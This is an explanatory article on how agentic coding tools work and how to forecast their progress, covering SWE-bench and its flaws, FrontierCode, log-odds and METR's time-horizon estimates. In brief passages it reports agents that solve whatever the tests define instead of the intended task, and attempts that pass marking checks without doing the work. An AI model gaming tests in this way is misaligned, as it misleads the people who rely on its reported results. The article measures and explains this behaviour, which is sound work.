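# How fast agentic coding tools improve, and how to forecast them six to twelve months ahead

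## What is an agentic coding tool, and what would a forecast of one predict?

An agentic coding tool is a language model joined to software that lets it read, edit, run and test code over many steps without a person directing each one. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Devin from Cognition and the agents inside Cursor, a code editor. A developer describes a bug or a new feature in ordinary language, and the tool works through the project's files until it has a change for the developer to review. These products first appeared in 2024 and 2025, and they have improved so quickly that anyone who buys, uses or regulates them has to plan around versions that do not exist yet, which requires at least an informal forecast.

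### One bug, start to finish

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) reproduces a real bug report from astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Astropy lets users combine small mathematical models into larger ones, and its function `separability_matrix` returns a grid of true and false values showing which outputs depend on which inputs. A user had combined a sky projection with two independent straight-line models. When the user listed the two lines separately, the grid correctly showed that each depended only on its own input. When the user bundled the lines together before combining them with the projection, the grid showed each line depending on both inputs, even though the overall model was mathematically the same.

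*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is OpenAI's own account of what happens when a request like this reaches Codex. The software around the model, known as the scaffold or harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use, a note of the current folder, and then the user's message. It sends this prompt to the model, which replies with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a command, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

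For the astropy bug the rounds might go as follows.

1. **Read.** The model requests a search for the function's name, then the text of the file where the search finds it.
2. **Plan.** It writes down what to check and in what order. Codex has a built-in tool for keeping such a plan.
3. **Reproduce.** It runs the user's example and gets the wrong grid.
4. **Edit.** The fault sits in a single line. When the code joins two models, it fills the right-hand model's part of the grid with ones, where it should copy the values already worked out. The model requests a change to that line.
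5. **Test.** It runs the example again, and after that the library's existing tests.
6. **Revise.** If a test fails, the error text becomes part of the next prompt and the model tries another edit. If everything passes, it writes a short summary for the user and the loop ends.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle in three phases (gather context, act, verify) and notes that a question about the code may need only the first. A chatbot that only writes code lacks the testing step, in which the output of a failed test gives the model information about its mistake. OpenAI trained codex-1, the model behind the 2025 launch, to rerun tests until they pass.

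Each round of the loop sends the accumulated history to the model again, and the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Bolin notes that a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Near the limit, the scaffold replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns users that this may drop detailed instructions from early in the session.

### The model, the scaffold and the effort spent

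On its own, the model only produces text. The scaffold supplies the tools, the memory, the instructions and the rules about which actions need a person's approval. Changes to the scaffold can therefore make a coding tool better or worse while its model stays the same.

Cursor's experiments with large groups of agents show that results depend on the model and the scaffold together, and that the scaffold can make a large difference. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that the company first gave all agents equal status and had them claim tasks through a shared file with locks. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because most of them were waiting. Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which finish them, and it could run hundreds on one project. The model also mattered, as GPT-5.2 kept going on long tasks where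 Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early. Lin thinks the wording of the prompts mattered more than either the model or the way the agents were organized. This is one company's account of its own system, with no controlled comparison, and that ranking may not hold elsewhere.

A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the effort and computing spent on getting the best performance from a given model. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists four effort settings for the model, from low to max. Running several agents at once takes still more computing. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that they usually use three to ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) as a single agent needs for an equivalent task. Two honest testers can therefore publish different scores for the same model. OpenAI's reported results for codex-1, for example, used the medium effort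 setting and left out 23 problems that would not run on its own systems. A forecaster who ignores such details may check a prediction against a score that measures something different.

### From completing lines to running teams

In June 2021 the code-hosting company GitHub (2021) released a preview of Copilot, the first widely known AI coding product. Copilot suggested whole lines or functions as a developer typed, but it had no loop, so the developer still had to run and test the code. It used an OpenAI model named Codex, and OpenAI gave the same name to its agent four years later. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) explains the two uses of the name. In older articles, "Codex" usually refers to the 2021 model.

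Cognition announced Devin in March 2024 with a command line, an editor and a browser in an isolated environment. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) reports that it resolved 13.86% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. The previous best was 1.96%.

Claude Code followed as a limited research preview on 24 February 2025. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* reported that in early testing the tool finished, in one pass, tasks that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. OpenAI released a command-line version of Codex that April and a cloud version on 16 May. The cloud version worked on many tasks in parallel, each taking between 1 and 30 minutes. OpenAI told users they still had to review all the code themselves.

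In 2026 developers of these tools began to run agents in teams. In January, Cursor's agents spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote more than a million lines of code. In February, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) described how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The result was 100,000 lines long and could build the Linux kernel. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reported that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM and Clang compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

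Carlini acknowledges that the compiler relied on an existing one, GCC, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and that its output ran less efficiently than GCC's even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features frequently broke old ones. The scaffold was little more than a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped. Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests, because agents left alone will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it isn't the intended one.

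Agents still worked together poorly in August. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) calls true multi-agent systems "still in their infancy". In its experiment, groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. With 80 agents, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code), but few were merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents both shared files and merged their work.

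### What a forecast has to state

A useful forecast specifies a quantity, a date, and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding which outcome counts. "Coding agents will be much better next year" is too vague to turn out wrong, so it is of little use. Because the outcome is uncertain, a forecast should also give a median and a prediction interval. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and the prediction interval is a range that the forecaster expects to contain the outcome with a stated probability.

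Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster predicts the highest score that will be published by 31 August 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 SWE-bench problems. The forecast has a median of 79% and an 80% interval from 74% to 86%. Only results on all 500 problems count, with one attempt at each. The actual best score by that date was 74.5%, below the median but just inside the interval. A scoring rule can combine the forecast and the outcome into a number to compare with the scores of other people's forecasts.

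The resolution criteria matter more than they seem to. A real forecast from that month, in the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted a score of 85% for "mid-2025". *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario, compared this with the 74.5% scored by Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August. A deadline of 30 June would have excluded that model.

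Every forecast also starts from a baseline, the current value of the quantity, and a wrong baseline can make the forecast wrong even if its growth rate is right. *AI 2027* estimated how much AI was speeding up AI companies' software research. The actual speedup was smaller than estimated, and the forecasters' main explanation is that their figure for early 2025 was too high. Their revised estimate for the end of 2025 is close to what they had originally assumed for the start of the year.

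### Four meanings of "coding AI in a year"

People who ask how good coding AI will be in a year may mean any of four quantities, so even a carefully worded forecast can predict one the reader didn't mean.

One thing a forecast could predict is the best benchmark score, which is the share of a fixed set of problems that the frontier (the best available system at a given date) gets right. This score is easy to check and widely published, but it covers only the problems in the set and can't rise past 100%.

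A forecast could also predict the hardest task that an agent finishes reliably. Researchers often express this as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. Carlini's compiler is weak evidence of what an ordinary user can count on for an ordinary request, because it was a deliberate attempt to find what models could "just barely achieve", at high cost and with a specialist designing the tests.

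A forecast could also predict uplift, which is how much faster real developers work with the tool. An uplift of 2x means they work twice as fast. Most employers probably care about this measure most, but it is hard to measure well. The AI Futures Project cites a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 tools. It also cites a later survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated their own coding uplift at a median of 2x. These results don't contradict each other, because the tools, people and methods all differed, but a forecast of uplift needs to specify all three.

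Finally, a forecast can predict how many people will use the products, how often, and what they will pay. By early February 2026, less than a year after its preview, Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Revenue depends on prices, marketing and available computing power as well as on the tools' ability.

*AI 2027* greatly overestimated progress on a coding benchmark but slightly underestimated revenue. It predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 percentage points from a baseline of 72% by mid-2025, but they rose only 2.5 points. It also predicted that the leading AI company's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion in 2025, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. The benchmark score would therefore have been a poor guide to revenue, although OpenAI's revenue is only a loose proxy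 for the coding-tool market because it covers everything the company sells, including ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions.

### Why six to twelve months

Many decisions about these tools run on a schedule of roughly six to twelve months. Firms set budgets and hiring plans a year at a time. A developer choosing how to organise a new project will live with the choice for months. If a regulator starts drafting a rule today, the tools will have changed before it takes effect.

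The period is also long enough for the models to be replaced several times. Carlini's compiler project in February 2026 used Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model. By 13 August the company's multi-agent experiments included Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. A forecast at this range is therefore mostly about systems that nobody outside the laboratories has tried. *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents* (Corwin, 2026) describes one hobbyist's experience of such a year. In late 2025 Corwin was spending an hour a night trying to add a single feature to a video game. By November 2026 agents on several computers were completing about eight pull requests a day, and Corwin spent the hour playing the game. Corwin organizes the account by model release because each new model removed one obstacle and exposed the next.

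In forecasts that look much beyond a year ahead, small disagreements about the rate of progress matter more than anything else. In early 2026 one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. Over six months the two rates imply growth of 2.1 times and 2.8 times. Over twelve months they imply 4.5 times and 8 times, a real difference but one that a prediction interval can cover. Over three years they imply about 93 times and 512 times. In that same quarter the group's median estimates of when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier. Nobody can check those dates yet, whereas a forecaster who writes down a six-month forecast every quarter can check the first one after six months.

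## How fast have scores on coding benchmarks risen?

The best score on SWE-bench, which became the standard test in announcements of new models, rose from about 2% in October 2023 to 80.9% at the end of 2025. Better models account for only part of that rise. The scaffolds also improved, OpenAI replaced the set of problems halfway through, and by the end some models had been exposed to the answers.

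### How SWE-bench marks a patch

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept a pull request only if the project had merged it, it resolved a reported issue, and it came with tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 problems.

For each problem, the agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the code from before the fix. It has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add, without ever seeing the tests. The grading software applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before and should now pass, along with others (a median of 51 per problem) that passed before and should still pass. A problem counts as solved only if every one of these tests passes, and the score is the share of problems solved.

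The projects average 438,000 lines of code, while the human fix changes about 33 lines on average, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit. The models tested in 2023 could not search the code themselves. A retrieval program picked files by matching words in the issue, and the model then wrote its patch in one go. At one of the length limits that Jimenez and colleagues tried, the program picked none of the right files in almost half of the problems. Claude 2 had the best result, 1.96%, and solved only 4.8% when the researchers gave it the right files. The starting score of 2% therefore describes a model without the loop of reading, running and testing code that makes a coding tool agentic.

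### From 2% to 80.9%

Better scaffolds drove much of the early growth in scores. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of an easier 300-problem subset of SWE-bench with an early retrieval scaffold and 28.3% with the best scaffold available. By August 2024, the best agent solved 20% of the full benchmark.

OpenAI suspected that many of the remaining problems were unfair. In one, a user reported that a function in the scikit-learn library ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the function to print a warning with the exact wording that scikit-learn's developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not read. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the problems. Three of them rated each problem, and a serious objection from any one of them removed it. They found tests that might fail a correct solution in 61.1% of the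 problems and vague descriptions in 38.3%, and the screening removed 68.3% overall. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest and called the set SWE-bench Verified.

Switching to the Verified problems alone doubled GPT-4o's best score, from 16% to 33.2%. The Verified set contained a larger share of quick fixes, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening removed impossible problems. Developers estimated that fewer than 10% of the Verified problems would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

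| Date | Score | Problems | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1.96% | Full set | Claude 2, no agent loop |
| March 2024 | 13.86% | Sample of the full set | Devin |
| August 2024 | 20% | Full set | Best agent |
| August 2024 | 33.2% | Verified | GPT-4o, best open-source scaffold tried |
| December 2024 | 71.7% | Verified | OpenAI's o3 |
| August 2025 | 74.9% | Verified | Best score in OpenAI's account |
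| End of 2025 | 80.9% | Verified | Best published score |

The August 2025 figure is slightly above the 74.5% that the AI Futures Project used for the same month. Different test settings could explain a gap this small.

The score on the Verified set rose 38 points in the last four months of 2024 and only 9 points in all of 2025. The smaller gain could mean that coding agents had stopped improving much, or that the test had little left to measure.

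### Why OpenAI gave up the Verified set

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, despite the screening in 2024. The most common fault was a test that required one particular implementation. In a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for features missing from the problem description.

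The 59.4% of 138 problems comes to 82, or about 16% of the whole set. If those 82 can't be solved from their descriptions alone, a model working only from the descriptions could not score much above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the problems, for 15 turns each, and all three produced details that they could only have learned in training. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's description and complete fix when given only the problem's ID.

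In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues tested whether memorization was raising models' scores by comparing results on older and more recent problems. Most models did about equally well on both, which suggested that memorization wasn't helping much. But those models solved under 5% of the problems, and by 2026 the problems and their solutions had been public for more than two years.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty. It doubted that these faults had held scores down to about 80%, because the many models it had run had together solved 87% of the set. OpenAI's audit is better evidence on the hardest problems, because OpenAI examined them one by one. The 87% figure is consistent with the audit, since a model that remembers a fix can pass an unfair test. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".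 The rise from 33% to the 70s is too large for these faults to explain, but the last few points are almost impossible to interpret.

### The harder tests that followed

As a stopgap, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test in the same style. OpenAI found some signs that models had memorised problems from this test too, but they were rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

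Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, the company behind Devin, argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that both SWE-bench sets check only whether code works, and that Pro's long, detailed prompts leave the agent too little to work out for itself. Their own benchmark tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's code. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

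Each FrontierCode task has a list of criteria, some of which are blockers. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including style criteria that a language model judges. Any tests the agent writes must fail on the old code, because a test that passes with the bug still present doesn't detect it. If a good solution differs from what the hidden tests expect only in a function name, another model adapts the tests to fit.

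One task shows how strict this can be. The agent had to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning that a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but printed the rest the old way. A user would see the same text, but the maintainers treated it as a blocker because a later change to where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output would separate the first line from the rest.

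In June 2026 Opus 4.8 led FrontierCode with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the hardest 100, in a slightly revised version of the test. Cognition then replaced the test with *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the new version. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A chart labelled only "FrontierCode" would therefore show a fall in October caused by the change of test. Cognition has a commercial interest in the ranking because it sells coding models, but its own SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9% on the new version.

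The Remote Labor Index is less like a programming exam, because it tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects where the agent's result is judged at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, against about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The projects include design, architecture and video work, so the index is evidence about AI agents in general, and a coding tool could improve a lot without its score rising.

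### Why scores follow an S-curve

A benchmark's scores usually rise slowly at first, then steeply, and then flatten near the top. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The best score in 2020 was 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and two years later GPT-4.1 scored less than four points higher. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical ceiling near 93%.

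The shape follows from the mix of problems. A weak model solves only the few easiest. If many problems are of middling difficulty, a modest improvement lets the model solve many more of them at about the same time. After that, only the very hard and the broken problems remain, so an improvement of the same size adds little to the score.

Near the ceiling, scores also stop separating good systems from mediocre ones. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) has results for seven models on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. All seven scored between 81.5% and 92.8% on version 2.1, but between 7.6% and 57.9% on version 4. SWE-2 came first on version 2.1, three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but scored 27.3% on version 4 to Astra's 57.9%.

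To compare gains at different points on the curve, forecasters often convert a score into log-odds. If p is the share of problems solved, the odds of success are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p/(1−p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 10% has −2.2. A rise from 50% to 55% is worth 0.20 units, and one from 90% to 95% is worth 0.75, because it halves the number of failures. For the Remote Labor Index the sum goes like this:

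- October 2025: ln(0.025/0.975) = −3.66
- November 2026: ln(0.413/0.587) = −0.35
- Rise: about 3.3 units in roughly 13 months

The best agent went from one success for every 39 failures to one for every 1.4, raising the odds of success about 27-fold.

How sudden the year's progress looks depends on the scale. In percentage points, more than half of it came in the step from the 21% of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to the 41.3% of Fable 5.2. In log-odds, the same step is just under 1 unit, less than a third of the total. That is still a big jump for one release, but on FrontierCode 2.0 the step from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 was only 0.14 units. (The comparison is rough, since FrontierCode gives partial credit.) A forecaster's estimate of how much better the new model was would have depended heavily on which test they saw.

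The rise in log-odds also depends on the highest score assumed to be possible. The formula assumes 100%, which gives a rise of 0.5 units in 2025 for the best SWE-bench Verified score. If the real limit is 87%, the share of problems that at least one model had solved in Epoch AI's runs, 1−p becomes 0.87−p and the rise doubles to 1.0 units. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 100% on ExploitBench, a security test, and the method can't be used on that score because the log-odds of 100% are infinite.

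### One scale for many benchmarks

Because each test wears out in a year or two, no single one can show a long trend. Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which fits one equation to the results of many models on many benchmarks:

log-odds of the score = a × (C − D)

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores together. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared, as long as other models' scores link their tests. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so a model at 150 isn't "50% better" than one at 100. Epoch's first version of the scale put GPT-5 at 2.7, and the current one puts it at 150.

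Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169, a gain that would take about four months at the usual rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record the same month. The index covers mathematics and other subjects as well as code, and a high score doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including these two, on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

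### Whether the units are equal

Statements such as "progress has doubled in speed" need a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A score measures performance on the test exactly, but the test is only loosely related to the ability that people care about, and the same gain in score can reflect a large gain in ability at one point on the scale and a small one at another. Someone who gets six sums right where a classmate gets four has probably learned more arithmetic, but that doesn't show they are one and a half times as good at mathematics.

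Lewis thinks combining benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. The distances between models on the Epoch index come from the S-shaped curve in its equation, which Epoch chose by convention and applies to every benchmark. Other curves would fit the data about as well and give different distances. People also design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. Growth on the index seemed to speed up in mid-2024, shortly before the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Many new tests of mathematics and coding also appeared around then, and by Lewis's figures the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. The apparent speed-up could have come from the reasoning models or the new benchmarks, and Lewis doesn't claim to have shown which.

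The argument is convincing within its limits, and it applies equally to log-odds. The 3.3-unit rise on the Remote Labor Index correctly describes how the odds of success on those projects changed, but it doesn't measure how much more capable the agents became.

Rankings are more reliable than the scores themselves. If one model clearly beats another on a sound test, it is probably better at the underlying work, whatever units the test uses. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came first and second on both versions of FrontierCode. The order was less stable lower down, where scores on the old version were close together. SWE-2, for example, fell from third to sixth of eight. A lead of two or three points on a nearly saturated test is weak evidence even of which model is better.

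Forecasters can also still predict the score itself. For example, the question of whether any model will have a published score above 70% on FrontierCode 2.0 by 1 June 2027 has a definite answer. A forecaster can use log-odds to estimate the probability without believing that the units measure capability, as long as the conversion produces good forecasts. Forecasters should specify which version of the Epoch index they are predicting, because Epoch can add benchmarks, and each new fit may change the values of old models as well as new ones.

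## How fast has the length of tasks that agents can finish grown?

Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has no ceiling at 100%, though it has other problems. The best-known estimates come from METR, which also ran the randomised trial of experienced programmers. In 2019 the best model could finish tasks that take a person about two seconds, and by November 2026 the best agents could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's published doubling time fell from about seven months in March 2025 to about 3.6 months in November 2026, but a good part of that fall comes from changes in which models and tasks the estimate included.

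### From a stopwatch to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a Python script that converts data from one format to another, with only example files to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster while keeping all its functions. Software scores every result.

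METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For the first version, they made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate.

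Agents then attempt each task several times, about eight in the original study and six by 2026. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR staff also look for attempts that passed the marking software's checks without doing the work, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its estimates. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, and several people decide how to score them.

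For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In log-odds the curve is a straight line:

log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The values of h and β are the ones that best match the agent's successes and failures.

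GPT-5 makes a convenient example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's first estimates for it, which give two points on the curve: 50% at 137 minutes and 80% at 25 minutes. An 80% chance has log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, so the second point gives β:

- 1.386 = β × (ln 137 − ln 25) = β × 1.701
- β = 1.386/1.701 = 0.815

From h and β, the equation gives the chance of success on a task of any length. It predicts that GPT-5 succeeds at 94% of five-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. The predicted success rate reaches 99% when tasks are about 30 seconds long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

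Even the 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks. As METR (2026) acknowledged that January, an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon, even if it does as well as before on short tasks. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so METR can't fit its upper and lower parts separately. Extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length.

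The last step is the trend. METR plots the horizon of each frontier model against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

ln h = a + b × release date

doubling time = ln 2 / b

For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, so b is about 0.0033 per day. They redrew the task families, tasks and attempts at random 10,000 times, and 95% of the resulting doubling times were between 166 and 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

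### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. People often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write in one go what a person would write in stages.

An agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks tends to succeed consistently at some and fail consistently at others. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 models. If attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83%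 were. A developer whose agent has just failed at a task therefore has less to gain from running it again than the 50% figure implies.

The people METR times are also new to the code. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on some of METR's own pull requests. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict, but were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A task that takes a newcomer two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes, so an agent that can finish two-hour tasks by METR's measure may not be able to finish tasks that take a maintainer two hours.

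Kwa and colleagues read through failed attempts to find out what had improved. Repeating an action that had already failed caused 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. Its failures were on harder tasks, since it succeeded at more of the easy ones. Recovering from mistakes matters more in longer tasks, which helps to explain why horizons grew so quickly.

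### Three versions of the estimate

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the task set to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models with the new tasks. Some of the 50% horizons changed as follows (in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets):

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
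| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The older models moved down and the newer ones up, so the line through them became steeper. The table below gives the resulting doubling times and the twelve-month growth each would imply.

| Estimate | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
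|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4 times |
| Version 1.0, later models added | Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times |
| Version 1.0, later models added | Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| TH2, November 2026 | Recent frontier models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

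About half of the drop in doubling time from seven months to four, which news reports often describe as an acceleration, comes from METR's switch to a new set of tasks. With the old tasks, starting the trend line in 2023 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 165. This part may well be real acceleration, since recent models improved faster than the long-run trend. Switching to the new tasks shortens it further, to 131 days, even though the models cover the same period. METR attributes this second change to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new set.

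The line's start date affects a forecast even more. Starting the version 1.1 line in 2024 instead of 2023 raises the implied growth over a year from 7 times to 17 times. A later start excludes slower progress that may no longer be relevant, but it also leaves fewer models, so one unusually good or bad release can tilt the line.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update on 20 November. METR created TH2, a new task suite, because agents had outgrown the old one. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the horizon now doubles every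 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. Agents still did worse than people on tasks that require judgement.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is just inside the interval METR gave in January for models since 2023. It is longer than METR's January estimate of 89 days for models since 2024. The new figure is good evidence that fast growth continued through 2026, but it doesn't show that growth sped up again during the year.

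### Claude Opus 4.6 and the top of the range

In February 2026, METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. Two weeks later, it lowered the estimate to about 12 hours without rerunning the agent, because it had made a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps a statistical fit from producing extreme values when there is little data. METR (2026) explained in a March note that correcting the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less.

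A correction of two and a half hours is small compared with the remaining uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the corrected estimate. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, a difference of about 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. For Opus 4.5 in January, the upper end was only about four times the lower.

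The range is wide because Opus 4.6 succeeded at most of METR's tasks. To estimate the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, but the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 reached 50% at a length where METR had few tasks. People had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Success or failure on a handful of tasks, whose lengths may be wrong, could move the result by many hours.

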